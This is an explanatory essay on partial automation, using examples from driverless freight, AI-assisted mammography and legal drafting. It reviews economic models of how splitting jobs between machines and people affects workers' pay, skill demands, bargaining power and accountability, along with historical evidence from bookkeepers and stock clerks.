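# Splitting one job between machines and people: what happens to the workers who remain

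## What it means to split one job between a machine and a person

Partial automation means that a machine does some of the work in a job and people do the rest. The work can be split in quite different ways. For example, a truck running Aurora's self-driving software carries food for chain restaurants in Texas along the highway between two distribution centres, and a driver from the distributor McLane takes it on to each restaurant. The two companies announced this arrangement in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. At that time, an observer who does not drive still sat in the cab because the truck's manufacturer had asked for one.

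Another example is the screening mammogram, an X-ray that radiologists search for early breast cancer. Under the usual Swedish procedure, two radiologists read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which software first gave each image a risk score. Most images then went to one radiologist, and only the riskiest went to two.

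In the third example, a lawyer must file a brief. A language model drafts the argument and proposes cases to cite. The lawyer checks that the cases exist and support the argument, rewrites the weak passages, signs the brief and files it.

### Tasks, bundles and hand-offs

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as driving the highway leg or drafting a contract clause. (*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls this unit a "step" and uses "task" for a block of steps that one worker handles.) The job bundle is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do, and it usually includes more than the job's name suggests. In the plan that Aurora (2022) published for its freight terminals, people collect the load's legal paperwork, couple the trailer, inspect brakes, tyres and lights, and drive the truck to the departure zone. At the destination, other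 people inspect the truck again, uncouple the trailer, and refuel and clean the truck. These are all remaining work, the tasks that people still do after partial automation. Some remaining work is new, such as driving the tractor past a calibration array to calibrate its sensors.

Firms often stop at partial automation even where they could go further. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a working paper co-written by Neil Thompson and Martin Fleming of MIT, treats automation as a spectrum from none to full. Krass explains in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce* that firms stop partway largely because, past some point, extending the system costs more than the extra labour it saves. In their computer vision case study, the researchers found that less than 4% of US labour compensation was attractive to automate.

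Every split creates at least one hand-off, the point where work passes between machine and person. Hand-offs take time. Aurora says preparing a truck at the terminal typically takes under an hour, according to an older report by the trade outlet FreightWaves. Context is also lost. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), each worker who receives a job midway has to reconstruct what came before. The lawyer with a machine's draft, for example, has to work out why it relies on one precedent and ignores another.

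### Three ways to divide a job

Freight companies divide the trip by segment, with the machine driving the highway and people working before and after. A local driver's day may hardly change, since the streets, loading docks and customers are the same. The long-haul driver loses the highway miles that made up most of the job. The division creates jobs at the terminals, but long-haul drivers are not guaranteed to get them. The observer in the cab is temporary. Quartz reported that the trucks Aurora planned to run with the manufacturer International would not need one, and Lockridge (2026) covered their launch that July in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*.

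When a job is split fully by case, software settles the easy cases alone and people see only the hard ones. The Swedish breast screening trial also split the work by case, but a radiologist still looked at every image. One radiologist read the images that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Reading workload still fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

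Division by case leaves people with fewer cases, and harder ones on average. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a similar shift wherever AI takes over most of a job, with people moving toward exceptions, validation or supervision. The software also only estimates which cases are easy and which are hard. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of the same commercial product on past screening data. The older release, which the Swedish trial used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the trial's rule, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone to one radiologist instead of the previous two with the older release.

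The lawyer's brief is an example of dividing a job by stage. The person handles every case, but only after the machine has produced a whole draft. The person's remaining work is verification, which means checking machine output before anyone uses it, and signing the result. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that clinicians already work this way with imaging reports. It also finds that AI tends to enter tasks whose output people can check against clear rules, tests or known answers. A lawyer can check a citation that way, but not whether the brief makes the best available argument. To judge that, the lawyer may have to redo much of the thinking that the draft was meant to save.

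Workplaces combine these three ways of dividing a job. The Swedish software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologist, which is division by stage. Under Aurora's 2022 plan, remote specialists would advise a truck that met a situation it could not resolve, which is division by case within a highway segment.

### Pay, skill, bargaining power, accountability

Splitting a job between a machine and a person can change the person's pay, the skill their remaining work demands, their bargaining power and their accountability.

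Pay is the easiest to measure and the easiest to misreport, because "pay went up" can refer to pay per worker or to total pay, and these can move in opposite directions when the number of workers changes. Suppose 100 clerks earn $50,000 each. If automation leaves 60 clerks earning $60,000 each, pay per worker has risen by a fifth, while total pay has fallen from $5 million to $3.6 million. If it leaves 140 clerks earning $40,000 each, pay per worker has fallen by a fifth, while total pay has risen to $5.6 million. Both patterns occur. Krass reports that over forty years accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

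Average pay in an occupation can rise even while many of its former workers lose, because the workers may not be the same people. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model what happens as AI changes the mix of tasks in each job. In the projection that McKay (2026) describes in *How much of your job will AI take over*, AI fully automates the processing and analysis of records, and average wages rise in the occupations that did a lot of it. But workers whose main strength was handling records tend to move to other jobs and earn less. The biggest gains go to people from outside those occupations who are good with customers but had been kept out by their weakness with records.

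Skill demands depend on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the routine ones, the remaining work needs more expertise per hour, meaning skill or certification that earns higher pay and keeps others out. If it takes the expert ones, almost anyone can do what is left. Krass gives the example of satellite navigation, which lowered the expertise needed to drive passengers, and notes that ride-hailing drivers now far outnumber taxi drivers. Workers can also be deskilled, meaning they lose an ability or never acquire it because the machine now does the work that gave them practice, so a job can demand a skill that it no longer teaches.

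Bargaining power is workers' ability to win a share of the gains, through scarcity, unions, licences or the threat to leave. It protects rent, the part of pay above what the worker could earn in the next best job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that the effect on workers depends largely on how much it costs to separate a job's tasks. If the cost is low, the employer can give the machine its part and hire someone for the rest. If it is high, the machine helps the worker, who keeps the whole job and a share of the revenue. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describes a worrying case in which coordination gets cheaper, little of each job may remain for people, more of them will be able to do it, and the rents will collapse. These results are theoretical, as is Fahn's finding that where adoption needs workers' cooperation, they resist most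 when AI erodes the rents in good jobs. In practice, truck drivers' unions are resisting. The Teamsters sued to have California's driverless-truck rules repealed days before the state issued its first permits to test such trucks, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

These outcomes can move in different directions because they have different causes. A lawyer who now mostly checks drafts may need more legal knowledge per hour than before and bill fewer hours. The lawyer is still responsible to the court for every line.

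### Who takes the blame

Accountability is having to answer for a result. Liability is its legal form, with damages or sanctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse the two, and a narrow focus on who must pay compensation neglects the duty to explain oneself. For example, a hospital's insurer may pay for a missed tumour while the radiologist has to explain to the patient what happened.

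Partial automation can take control away from a person while leaving them responsible for the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

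One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer function, and the pilots had to take over at once. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus aircraft. One pulled the nose up when recovery from the stall required pushing it down, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators listed causes including the frozen sensors, cockpit feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish attributes part of this to how autopilots are certified. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take control, so if the hand-off itself fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

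The other case has developed since Elish wrote. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Federal investigators later found that the software had misrecognised the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. But in 2019 a prosecutor found that the company was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

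This fits Elish's pattern closely, but it does not prove that the blame was misplaced. Vasquez's one duty was to watch the road, and she may have been watching a video instead. The stronger complaint is that Uber's safety depended on someone sitting idle and then taking over in an emergency, even though human-factors researchers had known for decades that people are bad at this.

Elish limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, not legal doctrine, and it does not apply to every system. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry. The idea is not an argument against automation itself, since automated flight is much safer overall.

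Experiments suggest that the habit of blaming the human goes beyond famous accidents. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judged mistakes made by teams of two. They held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, although the tasks were identical. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a chatbot recommends drugs that are unsafe for the patient and the nurse who failed to catch the error is blamed. The person seems especially likely to be blamed when the job is divided by stage, because they have signed everything.

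### How far to trust the evidence

Measured wages and job counts are the best evidence on pay because they record what happened to actual workers. But it is hard to tell from them whether software caused a change, because many other things change in an occupation over forty years and averages hide who left. The data also arrive late, and there is very little to measure yet for driverless freight.

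Experiments are better at establishing cause. The Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence about the screening method in that setting, but the trial did not measure radiologists' salaries. Reading work fell by 44%, which could lead to shorter queues or fewer radiologist jobs.

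Companies' statements about themselves are weaker evidence. Aurora's report that 1,400 restaurant deliveries were all on time may well be accurate, but it comes from the seller and covers a supervised pilot. The company's 2022 account of terminal work described a plan.

Projections deserve the least weight as evidence of what will happen to pay, but they are useful for showing what a result depends on. The wage gains in Freund and Mann's model follow from assuming that one kind of task disappears completely. *Partial Job Automation* (Mouton, 2025) finds that a model with several tasks per job gives sharply different predictions about AI from one that automates whole jobs. Other forecasts concern what AI can do, not pay. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 80% to 95% of the time by 2029 if current trends continue, but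 Thompson warns against reading lost tasks as lost jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines would displace radiologists. A decade later, the Bendheim Center lists radiology among the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring.

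## How economists model the work that is left to people

Economists disagree about how partial automation affects pay, largely because their models make different assumptions about how the tasks in a job fit together. Before pay is affected, a firm has to decide how much of the job to give to the machine.

### Why firms stop part way

The last gains in a machine's accuracy usually cost the most. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Thompson, Fleming and colleagues write a firm's cost of getting a task done as the labour it still needs plus the cost of the machine:

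cost = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

W is the wage cost of doing the task without a machine. δ is the share of the task that a machine could in principle do, and r is the fraction of that share it takes over. κ is the cost of building and running the machine, which rises with r because taking over more of the task requires a more accurate machine.

Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in wages and 60% of it is visual inspection. A system that takes over 80% of the inspecting cuts the wage bill to $52,000. If the system costs $30,000 a year, the firm saves $18,000. Raising that share to 95% would save another $9,000 in wages, but if the extra accuracy costs $25,000, the firm stops at 80% and a person does the rest.

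To measure how fast κ rises in practice, the researchers trained a computer vision model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of training data, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They then converted accuracy into labour saved, assuming that a worker's time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the machine removes. When there are only two categories, such as whether a part works or not, a small system saves 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size raises that only to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

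The researchers applied these curves to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, using wage and firm-size statistics and a survey in which 3,778 people familiar with the jobs estimated how often workers make mistakes. If each firm has to build its own system, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation.

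That 11% covers only computer vision, and it depends heavily on the assumption that firms don't share systems. If one system serves everyone in the economy who does the same task, full automation becomes the cheapest choice for 95.8% of those wages. The researchers conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their numbers support this only where firms can't spread development costs. A hospital that buys its mammography software from a vendor is closer to the shared case.

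Even full automation in this sense leaves people some work, because it applies only to the visual share of a task. A light truck driver's vehicle inspection includes about 20 visual checks, but the driver also listens to the engine and feels the tyres. The calculation holds wages, output and the list of tasks constant, so it can show how much work stays with people but not what they will earn.

### When one weak task spoils the result

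Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which every task has to go well. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so if one task has a quality of zero, the output is worth zero, however well the worker did everything else.

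The worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks done by hand. A machine can take over any task at a set quality. The worker then moves the freed hours to the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

For example, a job might have four tasks and an eight-hour day. The quality of a task done by hand equals the hours spent on it divided by two, and the quality of a task done by machine is always 0.6.

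| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.6 × 2.37 = 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.216 × 4 = 0.86 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.13 |

The machine does each task at a quality of 0.6, compared with the worker's 1, yet output rises by 44% when it takes over two tasks. If it takes over a third, output falls to about 14% below its original level, because the worker's contribution stays at 4 while the machine's drops from 0.36 to 0.216. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the general rule that output is certain to rise if the machine at least matches the worker's earlier quality on the automated tasks, and can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse.

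Because output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, the value of automating one task depends on how many others the firm has automated. Suppose the machine improves to a quality of 1, and renting it costs the equivalent of 1.45 units of output per task. Automating one task gives 2.37 − 1.45 = 0.92, which is less than the 1 the worker produces by hand, but automating two gives 4 − 2.9 = 1.1. A firm that tries the machine on only one task will therefore drop it, even though using it on two would increase net output. For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to automate several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. They also argue that exposure indices, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

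The model's weakest assumption is that more time keeps producing better work. In the table, a worker who spends four hours on a task does it twice as well as one who spends two. If quality stopped rising at 1.2, automating two tasks would reduce output to 0.36 × 1.44 = 0.52, about half of what the worker produced alone. Extra time may well help a lawyer improve an argument, but a driver who takes twice as long doesn't deliver a pallet of lettuce twice as well.

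Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job affects whether firms try to automate it. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm can save the whole salary if that is the last task in the job that a person still does, but it still needs the person if 19 others remain. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, because long-haul driving consists of a few core functions. That count depends on whether it includes terminal work, which people still do in Aurora's plan. But terminal work takes up little of the trip, and someone other than the long-haul driver can do it.

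### Who gets the gain

The extra 44% in the example goes to the firm first. How much of it reaches workers depends on how customers respond to a lower price and on whether the workers can claim a share. Demand elasticity measures how much more of a service customers buy when its price falls. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

Suppose 100 workers provide the service, the machines are free, and competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost. The table shows how many jobs remain after each worker's output rises by 44%.

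| Demand elasticity | Jobs if pay stays the same | Jobs if pay rises 20% | Jobs if pay rises 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| 1 | 100 | 83 | 69 |
| 2 | 144 | 100 | 69 |

If pay doesn't change, the price falls by 31% and customers get the whole gain. Employment then rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, the dividing line Imas gives. If workers take the whole gain, the price doesn't change, so customers buy no more, and 69 people do what 100 used to do. Pay and employment can rise together only if demand is elastic and workers take just part of the gain. With an elasticity of 2 and a 10% raise, for example, there would be 119 jobs for every 100 before.

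In the O-ring model, the quality of the remaining tasks limits the value of everything else, so a good worker is worth more than before and an employer might be willing to pay more. The employer will only have to pay more if workers who can do those tasks are scarce. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that better machines can raise the value of the remaining worker while also making it easier for the firm to manage without one. Once full automation is a credible threat, the effect on pay is hard to predict. High pay can also encourage automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* about jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere.

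### Jobs that come apart and jobs that hold together

Gans and Goldfarb assume that the worker who loses two tasks keeps the other two. But an employer could give the remaining tasks to a lower-paid worker. In the two-task model of Garicano and colleagues, whether that happens depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

In this model, a job is a weak bundle if the cost of splitting it between machines and people is low, and a strong bundle if that cost is high. In a weak bundle, workers lose out once demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, they keep a larger share of what customers pay. The same software can therefore have opposite effects in two occupations.

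AI also has to be good enough to do its task without help. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a talk summary, compares cruise control, which assists a driver, with autonomous driving, which replaces one. AI must be more capable to work alone in messier jobs, where tasks are tangled together and depend on relationships.

In *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains that a bundle of tasks can be expensive to split because often nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a minor bug may reveal a much harder problem with the account, and the agent who handled the routine part already knows the background. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate parts of calls from the routine ones would mean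 switching constantly between AI and human agents, and that the coordination would cost too much.

Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient and read the clinical record reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Liability is another reason to keep tasks together. When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake, and banks, regulators and clients want someone to take responsibility for all of the work.

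These costs limit how finely firms divide any work, with or without machines. Markus' Academy traces the idea to the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, repeats Garicano's example of a historian who is an expert only on 13 May 1775. Even with very deep expertise, the historian would spend too much time coordinating with the specialists on 12 and 14 May.

Garicano uses travel agents as evidence. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of the job, and that work moved online. Travel agent employment in the US is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The remaining agents moved into planning expensive, personalised trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano says the remaining agents earn more per hour than they used to. But the figures are weekly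 averages for whoever is left, so part of the rise may come from low earners leaving.

Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation. The US now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. They interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that lenders and regulators rely on.

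The theory can easily become circular if economists judge the strength of a bundle by whether the job survived, concluding that accountants must have a strong bundle because they kept their jobs and travel agents a weak one because they lost theirs. To predict anything, economists would have to measure how hard it is to separate a job's tasks before the machine arrives. In the talk, Garicano acknowledged that they lack good research on which bundles will survive. The difficulty of separating tasks can also change. Courts or legislatures could alter who answers for a machine's mistake, and software that summarises a case for the next person makes the case easier to pass on.

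### One check for a whole chain of machine work

Demirer and colleagues look at the order in which people do the steps of a job. If a machine does a single step, a person has to check the result. If it does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person needs to check only the final result. The expected human time for a chain is the time needed to check the last step, divided by the probability that the machine gets every step right, because the worker has the machine repeat the chain until it succeeds.

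Their numerical example has three steps. For concreteness, the table gives them names and counts the time in minutes.

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one machine attempt | Machine's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the data | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Run the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Suppose a job consists of collecting data, analysing it and writing a report. If each step is considered separately, only the report should go to the machine, because checking the data takes as long as collecting it, and the machine fails at the analysis so often that doing it by hand is quicker. The job then takes 35.4 minutes. If the machine does all three steps, the worker checks only the report, which takes four minutes. An attempt succeeds about 26% of the time, so the worker checks about four times on average and spends 15.6 minutes. The machine does the analysis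 even though a person is better at it, because a person doing it by hand would first have to check or redo the data.

This result assumes that a check of the final report catches every earlier mistake, and that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. According to the paper, the same reasoning still holds if each added step lengthens the check somewhat. In the example, checking the report takes four minutes, and the advantage over the step-by-step arrangement disappears if it takes more than about nine. That could easily happen in law, where a lawyer can read a polished brief in a few minutes without noticing that the machine overlooked the best precedent three steps earlier.

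The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has two steps that the machine does fairly well and two that it does badly. In one example, if the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps the machine does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Small improvements in AI may therefore change little until they make a longer run of machine steps worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once.

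The researchers tested these ideas on two sets of data. The first combines about 18,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, with human ratings of what AI could do and records of what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. O\*NET does not list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. The second contains 13,482 steps from business processes that practitioners had written down in order.

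In both sets, the steps that AI performs are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. And when two workflows have the same share of steps that AI could do, AI does fewer of them in the workflow where they are more scattered.

This fits the theory, but the data have gaps. Chatbot conversations show what individual users ask for, and firms may divide the work differently. To label the business processes, the researchers matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and this marked only 4% of the steps as done by AI. The tests also cover only the short run, in which jobs and wages stay as they are. The researchers say too little time has passed for redesigned jobs to appear in the data.

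### Broader jobs or narrower ones

Demirer and colleagues assume that, in the long run, hourly pay equals the sum of the skills a job requires. The worker earns that rate all day, including during simple tasks. A professor, for example, earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. A lower-paid worker could wipe it, but finding one in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saves. Firms therefore weigh the cost of paying for skills a task doesn't use against the cost of handing the task to someone else.

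AI affects both, as an example adapted from the paper's numbers shows. Suppose one task takes an hour and needs skill worth $30 an hour. The next needs skill worth $10 an hour and takes two hours, plus half an hour to pass the result to a colleague. If separate workers did the two tasks, the first would also spend three hours handing over the work, and the labour would cost $145. One worker with both skills would earn $40 an hour and finish in three and a half hours, which costs $140, so the firm combines the tasks into one job.

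Suppose AI now takes over the expert task, and checking its output takes an hour but needs only $10-an-hour skill. Two workers cost $65 and one costs $70, so the firm splits the job. If the checking takes only 15 minutes, two workers cost $57.50 and one costs $55, so the firm combines the tasks again. The paper therefore makes no prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Hourly pay falls either way, to $10 if the firm splits the job and $20 if it doesn't, because the job no longer needs the expensive skill.

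Gans reaches a more definite answer about job boundaries by asking how the machine connects to the rest of the work. Automation tends to split a job around the machine when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, and to widen the job when operating the machine takes knowledge that only the current worker has. AI that helps people pick up where others left off can change the boundaries without automating anything, a point that *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) also draws from this research. Gans adds that bundling may protect only the most senior person. An expert can keep their whole job while the firm eliminates the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task.

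### Why two people in the same job can fare differently

Workers in the O-ring example are interchangeable, but real colleagues are good at different things. When AI automates a task in Freund and Mann's model, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on a worker's pay depends on their full set of skills.

Suppose a job is half processing records and half advising clients. One worker scores 10 at records and 4 at advising, and another scores 4 at records and 10 at advising. Both average 7 and earn the same. After AI takes over the records, only the advising scores matter. The employer would now pay the second worker more, and the first worker would do better to look for a job that still uses their skill with records. For their projections, Freund and Mann estimate how such skills vary across real workers.

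This also makes it harder to measure how AI has already affected pay. Economists commonly compare wages in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and assume that each occupation's tasks stay the same. Gans shows that this method can get even the direction of the effect wrong. When AI starts to read images, for example, the skills a hospital rewards depend on how it divides the remaining work. It can give radiologists a broad role that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the software, or it can have senior radiologists concentrate on advising and hire specialists to monitor the software.

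Suppose AI lowers pay by 5% in jobs that keep the same tasks, while firms in the most exposed occupations split jobs into specialist roles that pay 8% more. A study that ignores the redesign would find that pay rose by about 3% and might conclude that AI raises wages for that kind of work. If firms had instead merged tasks into broader roles that paid less, the study would have exaggerated the loss. Gans finds that the error can go in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it without finding out how firms redrew the jobs.

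### Where the models disagree about pay

The models disagree most clearly about a job with one expert task and one routine task, when a machine takes over the routine one. In the O-ring model, pay can rise because the worker spends the freed time on the expert task. In Gans's model of job boundaries, pay depends on the most expert task in the job, so it stays the same unless the market price of that expertise changes. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run model, pay falls a little because the job requires one fewer skill, unless checking the machine's work takes as much skill as doing the task.

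If the machine takes the expert task, the models of Gans and of Demirer and colleagues imply lower pay. The simple O-ring model still allows a raise, because it treats all tasks as equally hard and all that matters is whether the worker does the remaining ones better.

Part of the difference comes from what workers can do with the freed time. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) sorts models by whether jobs tie tasks together and whether workers can shift effort between tasks. Where extra time improves the remaining work, as it might improve a lawyer's strategy, the O-ring result is plausible. Where it doesn't, the worker has fewer paid hours or, if there is enough demand, takes on more cases.

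The worker in the O-ring model can gain only while the remaining tasks stay with one person and few outsiders could do them. If the employer can separate the tasks cheaply, as in Garicano and colleagues' weak bundle, the raise goes to whoever has the scarce skill, who may not be the person who had the job before. Even when the tasks stay together, a worker may not gain if, as in Freund and Mann's model, they were hired mainly for the skill the machine now supplies.

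## Bookkeepers, stock clerks and bank tellers: what earlier automation did to the work that was left

Computers took over much of the routine work in US offices and stockrooms after 1980, so economists now have about four decades of pay and job counts to test their models against. Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks fared very differently. Bookkeeping clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables. Stock clerks checked goods against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Software could do a large part of both jobs, so most earlier theories imply that the two groups should have fared about the same.

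| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Bookkeeping clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson, whose 2025 article *Expertise* gives these estimates, trace the difference to the tasks people kept. Bookkeepers still had to solve problems and make decisions that take training, while stock clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

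### Who can still do the job

Autor and Thompson assume that a worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. They also assume that the tasks in an occupation stay together, so each worker has to be able to do everything that machines haven't taken over. They give the example of travel expenses. Filing a claim takes no special skill, but professionals do it themselves because only the traveller knows why they spent the money. In Garicano's terms, Autor and Thompson treat every job as a strong bundle.

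Suppose there are 100 workers at each of ten skill levels, and a job has tasks at levels 2, 4 and 8. Only the 300 workers at levels 8, 9 and 10 qualify. If a machine takes over the level-8 task, the hardest remaining task is at level 4 and 700 workers qualify. Newcomers enter the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If the machine takes over the tasks at levels 2 and 4 instead, the same 300 workers qualify, but they now spend the whole day on the hard task. Each produces more, no newcomers qualify to compete with them, and their pay rises.

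In the formal model, machines take over an occupation's tasks in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. Pay rises while they take the easier tasks, then drops suddenly when they take the last task that needs expertise, because anyone can then do the job. Years of rising pay therefore don't show that the next round of automation will also raise pay.

The model doesn't quite match the claim about bookkeepers. In the example, removing the easy tasks doesn't make the job harder to enter, because it always included the level-8 task. The model predicts that employment in such a job stays flat and falls only relative to the jobs that newcomers can now enter, but bookkeeping lost half a million jobs. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average difficulty of a job's tasks instead of the hardest one, and by that measure removing easy tasks does make a job more expert. Using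 the average may be justified because clerks in the same office probably did different work. If juniors posted entries while a senior clerk chased discrepancies, software that posts entries leaves nothing a junior can do. This would fit Gans's warning that bundling may protect only the most senior person.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. People who discuss a subject every day develop special words for things that outsiders describe at greater length in common words. A word that is rare in general writing and appears mostly in one subject is therefore a sign of expertise. "Elasticity" is one, because it is almost always used in discussing economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it isn't a sign of expertise because it appears in many subjects, from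 law to medicine.

Autor and Thompson took the scores from a guide to word frequency that educators use, compiled from 60,000 text samples. A ten-point difference on its scale means a tenfold difference in frequency, after an adjustment for how widely a word is used across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. They reversed the scale so that rare words score high, averaged the word scores in each task, and then averaged the task scores in each occupation.

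The method can mistake an ordinary word such as "mop" for an expert one because it is uncommon in print, so they corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know. They also warn that the method underrates tasks described in plain words, such as a physicist's "physical testing of materials", and executive jobs, whose descriptions are vague. Still, the measure accounts for about a third of the variation in pay across occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018, and much of that relationship remains when they control for workers' education.

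Autor and Thompson also had to work out which tasks had disappeared and which were new. The US government described occupations in 1977 and again in 2018, but in different words, so they used a language model to place each task description in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close neighbour in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close neighbour in 1977. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunches and started typing data into computers. The final comparison covers 303 occupations.

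### What happened to pay and jobs

In occupations whose tasks came to require more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise of one standard deviation in expertise predicts about 18% higher pay, and a rise of just a tenth of a standard deviation predicts about 5% fewer jobs. If an occupation gains 10% more tasks at the same level of expertise, pay rises by about 3% and employment by about 14%. Extra tasks therefore act like higher demand for the occupation's workers, while extra expertise acts like a smaller supply of people who can do the work.

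The pay result holds for both tasks that disappeared and new tasks. The employment result comes almost entirely from tasks that disappeared, and the employment estimate for new tasks is too imprecise to show much.

One standard deviation is a large difference in expertise, so these effects are smaller than they sound. A proofreader and an electrician are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Average expertise in clerical and administrative jobs rose by about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. At the estimated rate, that is worth about half a percent of pay per decade, while real clerical pay grew by about 4%. Some occupations changed much more than the average. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but on its own the change in expertise accounts for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth across all 303 occupations.

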